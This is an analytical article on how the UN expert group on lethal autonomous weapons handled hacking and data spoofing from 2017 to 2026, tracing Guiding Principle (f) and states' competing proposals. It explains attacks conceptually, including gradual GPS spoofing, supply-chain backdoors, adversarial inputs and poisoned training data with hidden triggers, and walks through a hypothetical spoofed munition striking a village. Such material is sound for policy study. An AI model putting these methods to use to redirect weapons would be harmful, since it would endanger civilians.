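# Hacking and data spoofing of autonomous weapons in the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, 2017 to 2026

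## The expert group and the ways an autonomous weapon can be hacked or deceived

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Software makes the choices that a gunner or pilot would otherwise make, so an enemy who breaks into that software or feeds it false information may be able to change what the weapon attacks. Governments have discussed this risk in Geneva since 2017, in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, as a small part of a larger argument over whether to ban such weapons, regulate them or leave them to existing law. Under principle (f), one of eleven non-binding Guiding Principles of 2019, states that develop or acquire LAWS should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. There is still no treaty on the subject. Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with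 minimal consensus* (2026) that diplomats at a conference in November 2026 could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

### The treaty and its expert group

The GGE works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering to combatants or harm civilians indiscriminately. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), explains that the convention itself contains only general provisions. The prohibitions are in five protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Any state bound by the convention (a High Contracting Party) may propose another protocol. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before anyone had used it,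 a precedent relevant to LAWS. By September 2026 the CCW had 128 parties, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026).

After informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, the parties set up the GGE, which first met in November 2017. It is open to every party and to other states, international organisations and campaign groups, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Cyber security was on its agenda from the start, though somewhat at the margin. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Vignard (2017) pointed out that a separate, closed UN group dealt with cyber operations, and that the two groups had almost no experts or diplomats in common.

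The GGE decides by consensus, so it adopts a text only if no delegation objects. One state can keep a sentence out of a report or block the whole report. In 2021 the group could not agree on how to record its own discussions. Some states would like to move the subject to the UN General Assembly, which can take decisions without consensus.

There is also disagreement over what the group should produce. A protocol is a treaty that binds only the states that join it. As of July 2023, 97 of the convention's 126 states had joined the protocol on explosive remnants. A political text, such as a declaration or the Guiding Principles, sets out what governments say they will do, but a government that ignores it breaks no treaty. The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 left the choice open by calling for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". *Artificial intelligence and international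 peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) explains that this phrase mainly refers to whether the instrument should be legally binding.

Either kind of text would rest on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians. These three rules govern how weapons are used, but IHL also prohibits some weapons in themselves, as *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* notes. These include inherently indiscriminate weapons, which nobody can aim at a specific military target or whose effects nobody can contain. The GGE confirmed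 in 2019 that this ban applies to LAWS. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the subject of Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review*, also requires a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be lawful before it develops, buys or modifies it. Whether this duty of legal review also binds states outside the protocol, as customary law, is contested, according to *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare* from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre.

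A weapon that an enemy can redirect is hard to classify under this scheme. It may be accurate and pass every test its owner runs until somebody interferes with it. One can argue that such a weapon is unlawful because its user cannot control its effects, or equally that it is a lawful weapon that needs protection, like any other military equipment. The answer depends largely on how the interference works.

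### Hacking: code, suppliers and data links

Hacking means gaining unauthorised access to a weapon's software, data or communications. The attacker needs a flaw to exploit, and any weapon will probably have one. In 2017 the GGE's chair asked whether autonomous machines could be made foolproof against hacking, and Vignard interpreted the industry experts' answer as a clear no.

The weapon's own code may contain a flaw. An intruder who finds it can plant hostile software that stays dormant until something triggers it. Until then the weapon behaves normally, so an operator has nothing to notice. Such flaws can last a long time. Heartbleed, an error that affected many of the world's computer systems, went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years. Because weapons of the same class run the same code, a single flaw may make all of them vulnerable.

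An attacker can compromise an autonomous weapon through its supply chain without coming near the finished weapon. Much of the relevant hardware and software comes from civilian companies, and armed forces often add military-level security afterwards. A hostile supplier, or a spy inside an honest one, can leave a backdoor in a component. Programming errors can have the same effect by accident.

An intruder could also break into the data link, the radio connection over which an operator sends commands and receives pictures. The intruder might alter those pictures or send false commands, for instance to change the target. The operator has a fair chance of noticing, since they may see the weapon do something that nobody ordered, unless the intruder has also falsified the display.

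Weapons that are not autonomous can be hacked or deceived in the same ways. After a 2014 review of US weapon systems, Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, concluded that nearly all those tested had significant cyber vulnerabilities.

### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming blocks a signal by overwhelming it with noise from a transmitter. A jammed satellite-navigation receiver, for example, loses its fix. The software and anyone monitoring the weapon can easily detect the loss, and the weapon can then switch to other means of navigation or abandon the mission.

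Data spoofing means feeding a system false data, such as a counterfeit signal, that it accepts as real. The standard example is GPS spoofing. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) explains that the attacker broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals at higher power than the genuine ones, the victim's receiver locks on to them, and the attacker then controls the position it calculates. Civilian GPS signals are neither encrypted nor authenticated, so the receiver has no direct way to detect a forgery. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to counterfeit, but a cheap drone may well carry a civilian receiver.

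How easily spoofing is detected depends largely on how gradually the attacker shifts the signal. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), which covers small drones and the systems that manage their traffic, says crude spoofing is easy to detect because it makes the drone's position jump. A skilled attacker first imitates the authentic signal and then shifts it slowly, so the drone drifts off course without obvious warning. Very small shifts are even harder to detect. According to the drone-swarm paper, most proposed defences ignore errors of up to about ten metres because ordinary GPS error is of the same size. A single drone can usually tolerate such an error, but in a swarm, where each drone steers by its neighbours, a slight error in one can make others collide.

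### Deceiving the software that recognises targets

An adversarial input is an object or signal altered so that a machine-learning system misclassifies it. Nobody has to break into the system, and the camera may be working perfectly, because the error occurs when the software interprets the image. Vignard gives the example of a stop sign altered so that a driverless car's neural network classifies it as a speed-limit sign and the car does not stop. The alteration can be so slight that a person still sees an ordinary stop sign. On a battlefield, a similar trick might hide a tank from a weapon or cause the weapon's software to classify a bus as a tank, and an operator watching the same video could see nothing wrong.

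An attacker can also tamper with the training data, the labelled examples from which the software learns to recognise targets, before the weapon is deployed. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council in partnership with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, describes how an intruder could mislabel examples or insert a hidden trigger, a pattern that makes the finished system misbehave whenever it appears. Bad labels can also cause the system to miss whole classes of object. A test will not reveal the trigger unless it happens to include that pattern.

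### What autonomy changes

Autonomy removes one of these vulnerabilities. A weapon that navigates and selects targets by itself needs no data link during the attack, so the enemy has no link to jam or take over. Vignard notes that some people treat this as an argument for more autonomy. Kunertova writes that jamming is possible only against autonomous platforms that communicate with one another. That can be true only of jamming communications, because a weapon with no data link may still depend on satellite navigation, which can also be jammed.

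The drawback is that a weapon out of contact may have no operator to catch an error, and its owner may not know that someone has compromised it. The longer it stays out, the more time an adversary has to find a weakness, and the owner may be unable to repair the software remotely, recall the weapon or shut it down. Even a supervisor with a working link may not notice a compromise. Vignard observes that machine-learning systems sometimes do surprising things that turn out to be good solutions. An operator who has grown used to this is less likely to treat surprising behaviour as a sign that something is wrong.

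Kunertova argues that AI creates no vulnerabilities fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, but that the consequences differ once armed forces depend on it. Vignard thought some weaknesses were unique to autonomous weapons or especially acute in them. They disagree less than it appears, because Vignard mainly adds that the operator may be absent or unable to intervene, which also concerns consequences. Kunertova's experts rated humans as more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power, because people fall for phishing and are misled by their own biases. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), a civil aviation study, reports that trained pilots can be deceived too. Keeping a human in the loop therefore reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

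### A spoofed munition over a village

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. In a hypothetical attack, an operator sets one to attack army trucks inside a square four kilometres on each side. An enemy supply route crosses the square, which is farmland, and reconnaissance has found no civilians there. A village lies three kilometres beyond the eastern edge. The recognition software sometimes mistakes a farm lorry for an army truck, so the operator's main precaution is the choice of square.

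To protect its convoy, the enemy transmits counterfeit GPS signals that at first agree with the real ones. The false position then drifts gradually west, and the autopilot, which is holding the munition to its planned circuit, corrects by steering east. By the time the error has reached five kilometres, the munition is circling above the village while its navigation software reports a position in the middle of the permitted square. The square's coordinates have not changed, but the munition now applies them to an area five kilometres further east, centred on the village.

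The camera detects a truck beside the market. The software checks that the position is inside the square, that the object belongs to the permitted class and that the time limit has not expired. Every check succeeds, and the munition dives. The software may have correctly identified an army truck, but the operator judged proportionality on the assumption that the truck would be on an empty road, not beside a market.

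A safeguard could have stopped this at several points:

- **When the false signal arrives.** A receiver that authenticates its signals would have rejected the counterfeit.
- **While the munition drifts.** The software could have compared its GPS position with another source. Kunertova describes drones that match pictures from a downward-facing camera against stored satellite images and inertial data, which are measurements of the drone's own motion.
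- **Before the dive.** A rule in the software could have blocked any attack while the sources disagreed. With a data link open, an operator could have seen rooftops on the screen and aborted.

These protections have drawbacks. Hackers and jammers can attack the data link. Extra sensors and shielding add expense and weight, which Kunertova expects to make them less attractive as weapons become cheaper. If a munition aborts its attack whenever its position sources disagree, the enemy can stop it with a crude spoof, so a commander has some reason to let it tolerate larger disagreements.

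### How real the threat is

The story depends on a false signal escaping detection, and there is experimental evidence that this can happen. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) tested a drone navigation system that uses deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns to steer by trial and error. The researchers used only false inputs that the autopilot's spoofing detection would not catch, and the attacks were still feasible. The experiment did not involve a fielded weapon. The 2026 survey's account of slow, unnoticed drift likewise concerns small drones and their traffic management, where the receivers are probably easier to fool than military ones.

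Kunertova's evidence on fielded systems comes from the war in Ukraine, where GPS jamming and communications blackouts already shape combat. The study's findings on poisoned data and deceived sensors rest only on expert judgement, drawn from interviews, a workshop and scenarios about the coming decade. Those experts thought the most likely attacks on military AI were blinding surveillance sensors, confusing algorithms with misinformation, damaging undersea cables and spying in suppliers' laboratories. Their list did not include spoofed navigation, perhaps because the study was about AI and false satellite signals are an older problem.

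## 2017 to 2019: how the safeguards principle was written and what it asks

States settled the wording of principle (f) in the early hours of 1 September 2018 and did not change it before endorsing the Guiding Principles in November 2019. Under the principle, a state need only consider safeguards. It need not install any particular protection, test one against an attacker or tell anyone what it decided.

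### How hacking entered the list

In 2017 the group's chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, questioned industry experts about the risk. Delegations discussed it again on 13 April 2018. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) lists cyber-attacks and the "hacking and spoofing of network-centric weapon systems" among the security challenges they mentioned, along with a new arms race, the weapons spreading to non-state groups and a lower threshold for using force. It does not name the speakers. Network-centric weapons depend on data links to other systems, so this phrase is narrower than the wording states later adopted, which also covers a munition that flies alone.

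Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology told the group on 12 April that rules-based systems, which follow instructions written by programmers, are more susceptible to hacking. Fung added that civilian industry was moving towards machine learning. But learning systems are not necessarily safer, because they are vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

Delegations also discussed loss of control, but mostly as a fault of the machine. They wanted measures to prevent indiscriminate harm by weapons that were no longer under human control. Another suggestion was that armed forces must maintain communication links with the weapon, even intermittent ones, so that people could take the final decisions on force. Neither passage in the summary mentions hackers, although an open link also gives them a way in.

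The April summary contains no list of principles. By the end of the August session there were ten "possible" ones, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). The sentence on safeguards was possible principle (e), worded exactly as it is today. The report does not say which state proposed it. After covering harm to civilians, arms races and the threshold for force, the report notes that delegations also raised proliferation, acquisition by terrorists, vulnerability to hacking and interference, and damage to confidence in civilian technology. All but the last of these additional concerns ended up in possible principle (e). Its odd mixture of subjects seems to come from the drafters gathering the remaining security concerns into one sentence.

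The expert group drafted its 2018 conclusions quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists drafts from 29, 30 and 31 August and a last version from 1 September. Ray Acheson followed the talks for Reaching Critical Will, which is part of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Acheson (2018) wrote in *Effectuating our intention* that some delegations practically rewrote the text on 30 August. After the final night, Acheson (2018) reported in *Mind the downward spiral* that few seemed to have expected to negotiate principles at all. Latin American governments refused to accept any mention of the weapons' supposed benefits, and the United States and Russia argued that human rights law did not necessarily apply.

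Cyber-security is not among the disputes that Acheson describes, which is unsurprising because no armed force wants an enemy to take over its weapons and the sentence commits nobody to spending money. A shortage of technical people at the meeting may also have kept the wording general. ICT4Peace (2018), a foundation that took part, thought the technology sector was underrepresented in the debate. It also recorded that the meeting ran eight hours over time and ended at 1:10 am.

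### From possible principle to endorsed principle

Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the group made two changes to the list in 2019. It dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, on the interaction between people and machines, as principle (c). The addition moved legal review from (d) to (e), the safeguards sentence from (e) to (f) and risk assessment from (f) to (g). The wording of all three stayed the same.

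Most of the argument that year was about the new principle, and the last meeting ended at 03:08 on 22 August. According to Acheson's *While a few countries control the CCW* (2019), the United States objected to any reference to "human control", and France, Russia and the United Kingdom were the most vocal in support. Hacking had become less prominent. The paragraph on security risks in the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) covers an arms race and proliferation but not hacking. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, paraphrasing the 2018 list, also mention safeguards only in connection with terrorists and proliferation.

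The High Contracting Parties met in Geneva from 13 to 15 November 2019 and endorsed the eleven principles, which form the third annex to the United Nations' *Final report* (2019) on that meeting. They adopted the report by consensus, but negotiated it behind closed doors, without civil society or interpreters, according to Acheson (2019), in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?*

Endorsement did not make the principles law. Their opening paragraph presents them as guidance for "the continued work of the Group", and states affirmed them without prejudice to the result of future discussions. Richard Moyes concluded in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) that they were never meant as an end in themselves. (Article 36 is a British campaign organisation that shares its name with the treaty article on legal review.) Still, if a state ignores principle (f),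 other governments can point out that it accepted the text, or at least did not block it.

### Principle (f), phrase by phrase

The principle applies "when developing or acquiring new weapons systems". It doesn't cover use, or maintenance and software updates unless a state counts an updated weapon as new. This is a serious gap for hacking, because a flaw may come to light long after the purchase, as Heartbleed did. Knut Dörmann of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the group in August 2018 that states already had difficulty deciding which changes to an existing system required a new legal review. They would have the same difficulty deciding when to consider safeguards again.

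For the principle to apply, the weapon must also belong to the "emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS, a term for which the group had no agreed definition. According to the 2018 UN report, some delegations said the talks did not concern existing weapons, while others thought the systems under discussion already existed. A government can therefore argue that the principle does not cover a munition it is buying.

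The word "appropriate" applies to the non-physical safeguards, and each state judges for itself what is appropriate. This allows for sensible differences, since an encrypted receiver that would double the price of a small drone may be justified on a long-range missile. But the text does not tie the level of protection to the harm an enemy could do by redirecting the weapon.

The bracketed text gives one example of such safeguards, cyber-security "against hacking or data spoofing". The word "including" leaves the list open, so a state could also consider jamming or adversarial inputs. An adversarial input may not count as data spoofing, since the camera's data are genuine.

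The rest of the sentence concerns physical security, acquisition by terrorist groups and proliferation. Hacking fits reasonably well with these risks, since they all involve the wrong people getting hold of a weapon. Spoofing doesn't fit well, because an attacker who never has access to the weapon can make it strike the wrong place while it remains in its owner's service. The principle does not mention civilians, who may be there. Moyes read the paragraph as a general requirement to manage access to weapons "with some specific 'high-tech' issues thrown in", and pointed out that it could apply to any weapon. Moyes also objected to the words "terrorist groups", because every party to a conflict can commit crimes of terror.

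The principle's last words, "should be considered", are its weakest. They do not prescribe a result or specify who should do the considering, which could be a ministry, a manufacturer or the armed forces.

Suppose a defence ministry is buying the loitering munition from the village example. An engineer notes in the file that its civilian GPS receiver is open to spoofing and that a better receiver would raise the price by a fifth. The minister reads the note, decides to spend the money on more munitions instead, and signs the contract. The ministry has complied with principle (f). It would still have complied if the munition later struck the village, and the engineer's note would be evidence of its compliance. A ministry that never considered spoofing would have departed from the principle, but ministries have no duty to report, so other governments could not tell which of the two had complied.

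### Read with legal review and risk assessment

Principles (e) and (g) close some of these gaps. They cover more weapons than principle (f) does, and both ask for more than consideration.

| Principle | Which weapons | When | What the state is to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| (e) Legal review | Any new weapon, means or method of warfare | Study, development, acquisition or adoption | It "must" determine whether international law would prohibit use in some or all circumstances |
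| (f) Safeguards | New weapons based on emerging technologies in the area of LAWS | Development or acquisition | It "should" consider security, safeguards, terrorist acquisition and proliferation |
| (g) Risk assessment | Emerging technologies in any weapons system | Design, development, testing and deployment | It "should" make risk assessments and mitigation measures part of the cycle |

Principle (g) matters most for the ministry in the example. It calls for both risk assessment and mitigation, and although it does not mention hacking, an enemy's interference is an obvious risk to assess. A ministry that noted the weak receiver and did nothing would satisfy (f) but not (g). It could easily fix this, for instance by telling operators to keep the munition further from villages. Moyes thought (g) perhaps the only principle that opened "some productive space", because a risk assessment could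 cover unpredictable behaviour and cumulative harm that IHL does not capture.

Legal reviewers might also catch the problem if they count foreseeable spoofing among the "circumstances" of the munition's use. They may then restrict where the armed forces can use it, or reject it. If they examine only how it works without interference, they will probably approve it. The wording of (e) allows either approach. Moyes wrote that (e) added nothing of value, because it restates an existing treaty duty without implying that the whole duty binds every state as customary law.

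Together, the three principles set no standard for how well a weapon must resist attack. Principle (g) lists testing as a stage of the cycle but does not require a test against a skilled attacker. Ordinary trials could easily miss a slow GPS drift or a trigger hidden in the training data. The principles also do not require a state to publish its findings or let outsiders check them.

Delegations had discussed stronger measures, none of which went into the principles. The group also concluded in its 2018 report that, where feasible and appropriate, verification and certification procedures must cover "all likely or intended use scenarios". An enemy spoofing satellite signals is surely a likely scenario. In the same passage, the group encouraged states to share their experience, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. There were also proposals for a standing group of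 technical experts under the CCW and for a collection of good national practice on legal reviews.

The main objection to outside checks was that verifying a state's legal reviews could amount to interference in its national affairs. A better objection for cyber-security is that a detailed account of a weapon's defences would help anyone who wanted to defeat them. That is a good reason to keep test results secret, but a much weaker one for hiding whether a test took place or what kind of attacker it simulated.

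### An early harvest or a substitute for law

Supporters in 2018 called the principles an "early harvest", a first result that states could update as the work went on. France and Germany had proposed a political declaration on LAWS, and in 2019 they argued that the principles could form its basis. Through the Alliance for Multilateralism they also issued a declaration that attached the eleven principles and encouraged states to promote them worldwide. Moyes was unimpressed because the text had not changed, yet both governments could use the new label to say that they had delivered the declaration they had promised.

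Acheson warned in 2018 that governments could later use a document of this kind to limit discussion, and called the November 2019 outcome the "lowest common denominator". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, said in 2019 that without a clear mandate to negotiate, states should take the subject to another forum, such as the UN General Assembly.

Governments disagreed mainly over whether national procedures were enough. Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States saw no need for further legal measures because existing IHL applied in full. The European Union and the Netherlands wanted states to be more open about their legal reviews and to share good practice, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin. Austria replied that reviews alone might not be enough, since each state conducts them at its own discretion and they do not help to develop international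 standards. Austria was speaking of principle (e), which is based on a treaty. The criticism applies more strongly to principle (f), which has no treaty basis and also lets each state choose its own safeguards.

PAX's *Convergence?* (2019), a peace organisation's survey of European positions, quotes a draft report under which the group "may further develop and elaborate" the principles. In November the parties gave the group ten days of meetings in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021. The group was to use the principles, among other material, as a basis for recommendations on a "normative and operational framework". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin note that the chair had kept the recommendations for this work broad so that states with opposing aims could accept them.

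## 2020 to 2023: prohibition or national safeguards

From 2020 to 2023 the expert group argued mainly about human control, and hacking remained a side issue. The United States and five allies treated hacking as a risk for each state to guard against in its own weapons. Supporters of a ban objected more broadly to unpredictable weapons. That objection could also apply to a weapon that an enemy has redirected, though many supporters seem to have been thinking of machines that go wrong by themselves.

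### The 2020 commentaries

In 2020 governments wrote commentaries on how to put the Guiding Principles into practice. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists 24 states that submitted their own, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States.

The eleven-page *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) devotes only two sentences to principle (f). The first places the principle's subject among issues that responsible states should consider, including those "not addressed specifically by IHL". The second cites an existing Pentagon rule. The United States offered seven good practices on legal review under principle (e), but nothing under (f) for the group to adopt.

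That rule is in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires designers to include appropriate safeties, "anti-tamper mechanisms, and information assurance". These are meant to limit the consequences if a weapon attacks something it should not, or if unauthorised people take control of it. Anti-tamper mechanisms make it harder for somebody who gets hold of a weapon to study or alter its components. Information assurance is an older term roughly equivalent to cyber-security.

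The directive goes further than principle (f) because designers must build the protection as well as consider it. The defence ministry in the earlier example noted that its munition had a weak GPS receiver and bought the munition anyway. That note alone would not have satisfied the directive, and someone would have had to argue that a civilian receiver was "appropriate". But the Pentagon decides what is appropriate for its own weapons, and it can change the rule without asking any other government. The commentary quoted the 2012 directive as updated in 2017, a version that the Pentagon replaced in January 2023.

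Much of what other states wrote that year concerned human control. In *'Autonomous' Weapons*, Minor (2020) surveyed 30 commentaries and working papers for the campaign organisation Article 36. Minor mentions neither hacking nor spoofing, though the survey was not meant to be comprehensive. More than ten commentaries discussed predictability or foreseeability. The worries Minor quotes are about the machine itself. Switzerland mentioned systems that might "evolve", and Sweden mentioned systems that set their own goals. Spoofing can also make a weapon's effects unpredictable, because an enemy can feed it false coordinates without changing how it works.

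Some of the controls that states suggested would still help against interference. At least 14 commentaries mentioned limits on time and area. An area limit did not protect the village in the earlier example. A time limit would have been more useful because a slow drift takes time, provided the munition's clock did not depend on the satellite signal. At least 14 commentaries also mentioned technical elements such as contact with the weapon, recall or self-destruction. Recall needs a data link, which an enemy can jam or break into. Minor wanted states to agree on principles of human control first, and warned against relying on "imagined technical fixes".

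According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the group's chair, Jānis Kārkliņš, identified six recurring areas of agreement in states' written contributions. One was that the Guiding Principles apply throughout a weapon's life cycle. This would extend principle (f) beyond development and acquisition, but it was the chair's reading of the contributions and did not amend the principle.

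### The two-tier approach and the proposals of 2021 to 2023

Many supporters of new rules favoured a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In 2020 nine states, including Austria, Brazil and Germany, acknowledged in a joint commentary that such a structure could be useful. Supporters disagreed about where to draw the line. Human Rights Watch (2021) wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and to require such control over all the others. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021), by the Dutch government advisory bodies AIV and CAVV, recommended banning fully autonomous weapons and regulating semi-autonomous ones.

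Hacking could belong in either tier, since a treaty might ban weapons that an enemy can redirect, or allow them and require states to protect them. Ten states touched on the second possibility in 2021. Automated Decision Research's *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023), a report from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, quotes their view that predictability, reliability, oversight and limits on time and area are needed to "avoid technical vulnerabilities", among other purposes. The phrase could refer to programming errors as easily as to weaknesses an enemy might exploit.

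The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) provided the wording that would best support a ban. According to Automated Decision Research, it recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose design or use prevents people from understanding, predicting and explaining their effects well enough. The recommendation does not mention hacking, but it applies whatever the cause of the unpredictability.

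*Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), a non-binding text from Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, repeats the eleven Guiding Principles and then lists twelve good practices in human-machine interaction. One of them is "providing for" physical security and safeguards against hacking or data spoofing. This improves on principle (f) because a state would provide the safeguards instead of considering them, and could do so at any stage of a weapon's life. But the text describes the practices only as ones that "can" strengthen compliance with IHL and reduce risk, so a state that ignored them would break no commitment.

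The same six governments used "must" for prohibitions. Under their text, autonomous weapons must not be designed to attack civilians or to cause them invariably excessive harm. These prohibitions would not cover a munition designed to hit trucks, even if its receiver were easy to spoof. The six also wanted developers to ensure that users can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, as the circumstances of use may require. That clause could cover spoofing, but the governments did not connect the two.

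Other proposals differed in legal form. Argentina, the Philippines and nine other states submitted a draft for a sixth CCW protocol in 2022. In 2023 the United States led a group that proposed draft articles, and Pakistan proposed an international legal instrument. All five working papers for the expert group's March 2023 meeting referred to reliability or predictability, according to Automated Decision Research.

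The same report quotes statements by China and Russia endorsing human control. China wanted weapons to remain under human control at all times and wanted to avoid their "abuse, misuse and malicious use". Russia wrote in March 2023 of the need to maintain human control over weapons with AI. Neither quotation mentions enemy interference, and the term "human control" does not address it well. A hijacked weapon may well be under the hijacker's control, which is still human control, so a rule against hijacking would have to specify whose control it protects.

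None of this reached the consensus text of 2022, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), which does not mention hacking, spoofing or cyber-security. The report lists the options delegations had discussed, from a binding treaty and a set of prohibitions and regulations to no further legal measures, without choosing between them. The group spent most of its July session on the draft report. The report does not withdraw principle (f), but the group did not develop it either.

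| Text | What it covers | Key wording | Role of hacking or spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle (f), 2019 | Hacking and data spoofing | "should be considered" | Safeguard |
| Directive 3000.09, as the United States quoted it in 2020 | Unintended attacks and loss of control to unauthorised people | "will be designed" | Safeguard |
| Ten states, 2021 | "Technical vulnerabilities" | "are needed" | Possibly one reason for predictability and limits on use |
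| ICRC recommendation | Effects that users cannot sufficiently predict | "should be expressly ruled out" | Ground for prohibition, if it extends to interference |
| Six-state paper, 2022 | Hacking and data spoofing | "can strengthen compliance" | Safeguard |
| Group's report, 2022 | No mention | None | None |

### The argument for prohibition

The argument for banning weapons that an enemy can redirect starts from the IHL rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution, which all require attackers to judge what a weapon is likely to hit. If an enemy can change the target after launch, the attacker cannot estimate the harm to civilians, because it depends on what the enemy does. If states should not have autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects, as the ICRC holds, then these weapons should be banned. It is uncertain how much of this is already law, as SIPRI (2021) found that states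 and independent experts disputed how, and how far, existing IHL limits autonomous weapons.

Taken literally, the argument would also justify banning weapons that are not autonomous, because they are vulnerable too, as Gilmore's 2014 review showed. Supporters of a ban need a further reason to single out autonomous weapons.

Hacking is more dangerous when many weapons share the same code and have no operators watching them. An intruder who hijacks a piloted drone controls one drone until the pilot notices. If a thousand loitering munitions run the same flawed software, an intruder might redirect many of them within an hour, perhaps with nobody watching. This is a good reason to be stricter about large numbers of weapons that operate out of contact. It doesn't apply equally to every autonomous weapon, and a munition that needs no data link is safer from hijacking in that respect.

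Supporters can also point out that interference differs from ordinary error because an enemy chooses when to interfere. A commander can allow for a weapon that misses once in a hundred shots. With interference, however, a munition that flew correctly in a thousand trials could go astray on every flight near a hostile transmitter. Commanders do estimate other enemy actions, such as air defence, but a skilled spoofer leaves them less evidence to work from.

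The main difficulty with a ban is deciding what it should cover. The blinding-laser protocol could ban a type of weapon because that type was designed to blind, and a better component would not have changed that. But a better GPS receiver can protect a loitering munition from spoofing without making it less autonomous, and the same munition may be safe in one valley and easy to mislead in the next. The United States and the six governments treat a weapon as inherently indiscriminate if nobody can use it in accordance with IHL. A munition with a weak receiver is not inherently indiscriminate under that test, since a commander can use it where the enemy has no transmitter.

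Adversarial inputs make a stronger case for a rule covering a whole type of weapon. If engineers cannot make learned target recognition resist deliberately altered objects, every weapon that relies on it has the same weakness, whoever builds it. Even so, limiting what these weapons attack and where they operate may be enough. In 2020 Switzerland suggested limiting a weapon's target profile, the set of sensor readings that its software treats as a target, according to where the weapon operates. If the software attacks only warships on the open sea, for example, an enemy has little chance of tricking it into attacking a bus.

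### The argument for engineering, testing and legal review

The opposing argument is that, because an enemy can attack any networked weapon, states should build weapons better, test them and review them. The six governments' paper contains most of what a reply to the case above would need, though they did not present it as one. They recommended rigorous testing in realistic conditions. They also suggested that legal reviewers advise on practical measures, including the cyber safeguards, so a reviewer might approve the loitering munition only if it has an encrypted receiver.

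This approach suits a vulnerability that varies between designs. Unlike a ban on the whole type, it also lets a state fix a flaw without giving up the weapon. But it depends on the tests, and ordinary tests are designed to find existing faults, while an attacker can search for flaws the testers missed and change methods after the weapon has passed. Testing therefore needs people who try to break into the weapon and deceive its sensors. A realistic test environment could include such people, but the paper does not require them.

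A weapon may also not get a new review when it needs one. The six governments wanted a new review when a modification "significantly changes the use" of a weapon. The United States described a broader practice, in which lawyers check whether any modification raises a legal issue and also look at new ways of using an old weapon. Neither rule applies when only the enemy's methods change. If the munition passed its review when the enemy had only crude jammers, and two years later the enemy learned to shift a GPS signal slowly, no new review would be due, although the old one might now be wrong.

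National safeguards are also likely to be weakest where foreign civilians bear the risk. Even without a treaty, a state has a strong reason to stop an enemy from turning its weapons on its own troops. It has less reason to pay for a receiver that mainly protects a village on the enemy's side. The interests do overlap, since a munition that hits the market has failed to stop the convoy. But a ministry may find it cheaper to accept some losses and buy more munitions, as the one in the example did.

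The law may not correct this afterwards. In the American view, unintended harm to civilians from accidents or equipment malfunctions is not in itself a violation of IHL, and a decision is judged on the information available at the time. The commentary does not discuss spoofing, but on the same reasoning an operator who had no warning of the false signal would probably not have broken any rule. Responsibility might then lie with whoever bought the receiver. The United States accepts that designers and officials who authorise acquisition are responsible for their decisions "governed by IHL". It is doubtful that choosing a GPS receiver is such a decision, especially if IHL does not specifically address cyber-security.

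The commentary itself contains a good answer to that doubt. It lists the performance of a weapon's autonomous functions among the facts that should inform a judgement of proportionality. A known weakness to spoofing affects that performance wherever the enemy can exploit it. So a commander who knows about the receiver's weakness has to take it into account, even if no rule of IHL mentions cyber-security. But the commander has to know about it first, so the engineer's note is more useful in the operating manual than in a procurement file.

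### Who could check

Under the six-state text, each government would check itself, choosing how to conduct its legal reviews and applying the good practices "as appropriate" in its own system. Sharing its experience with others would be voluntary and subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

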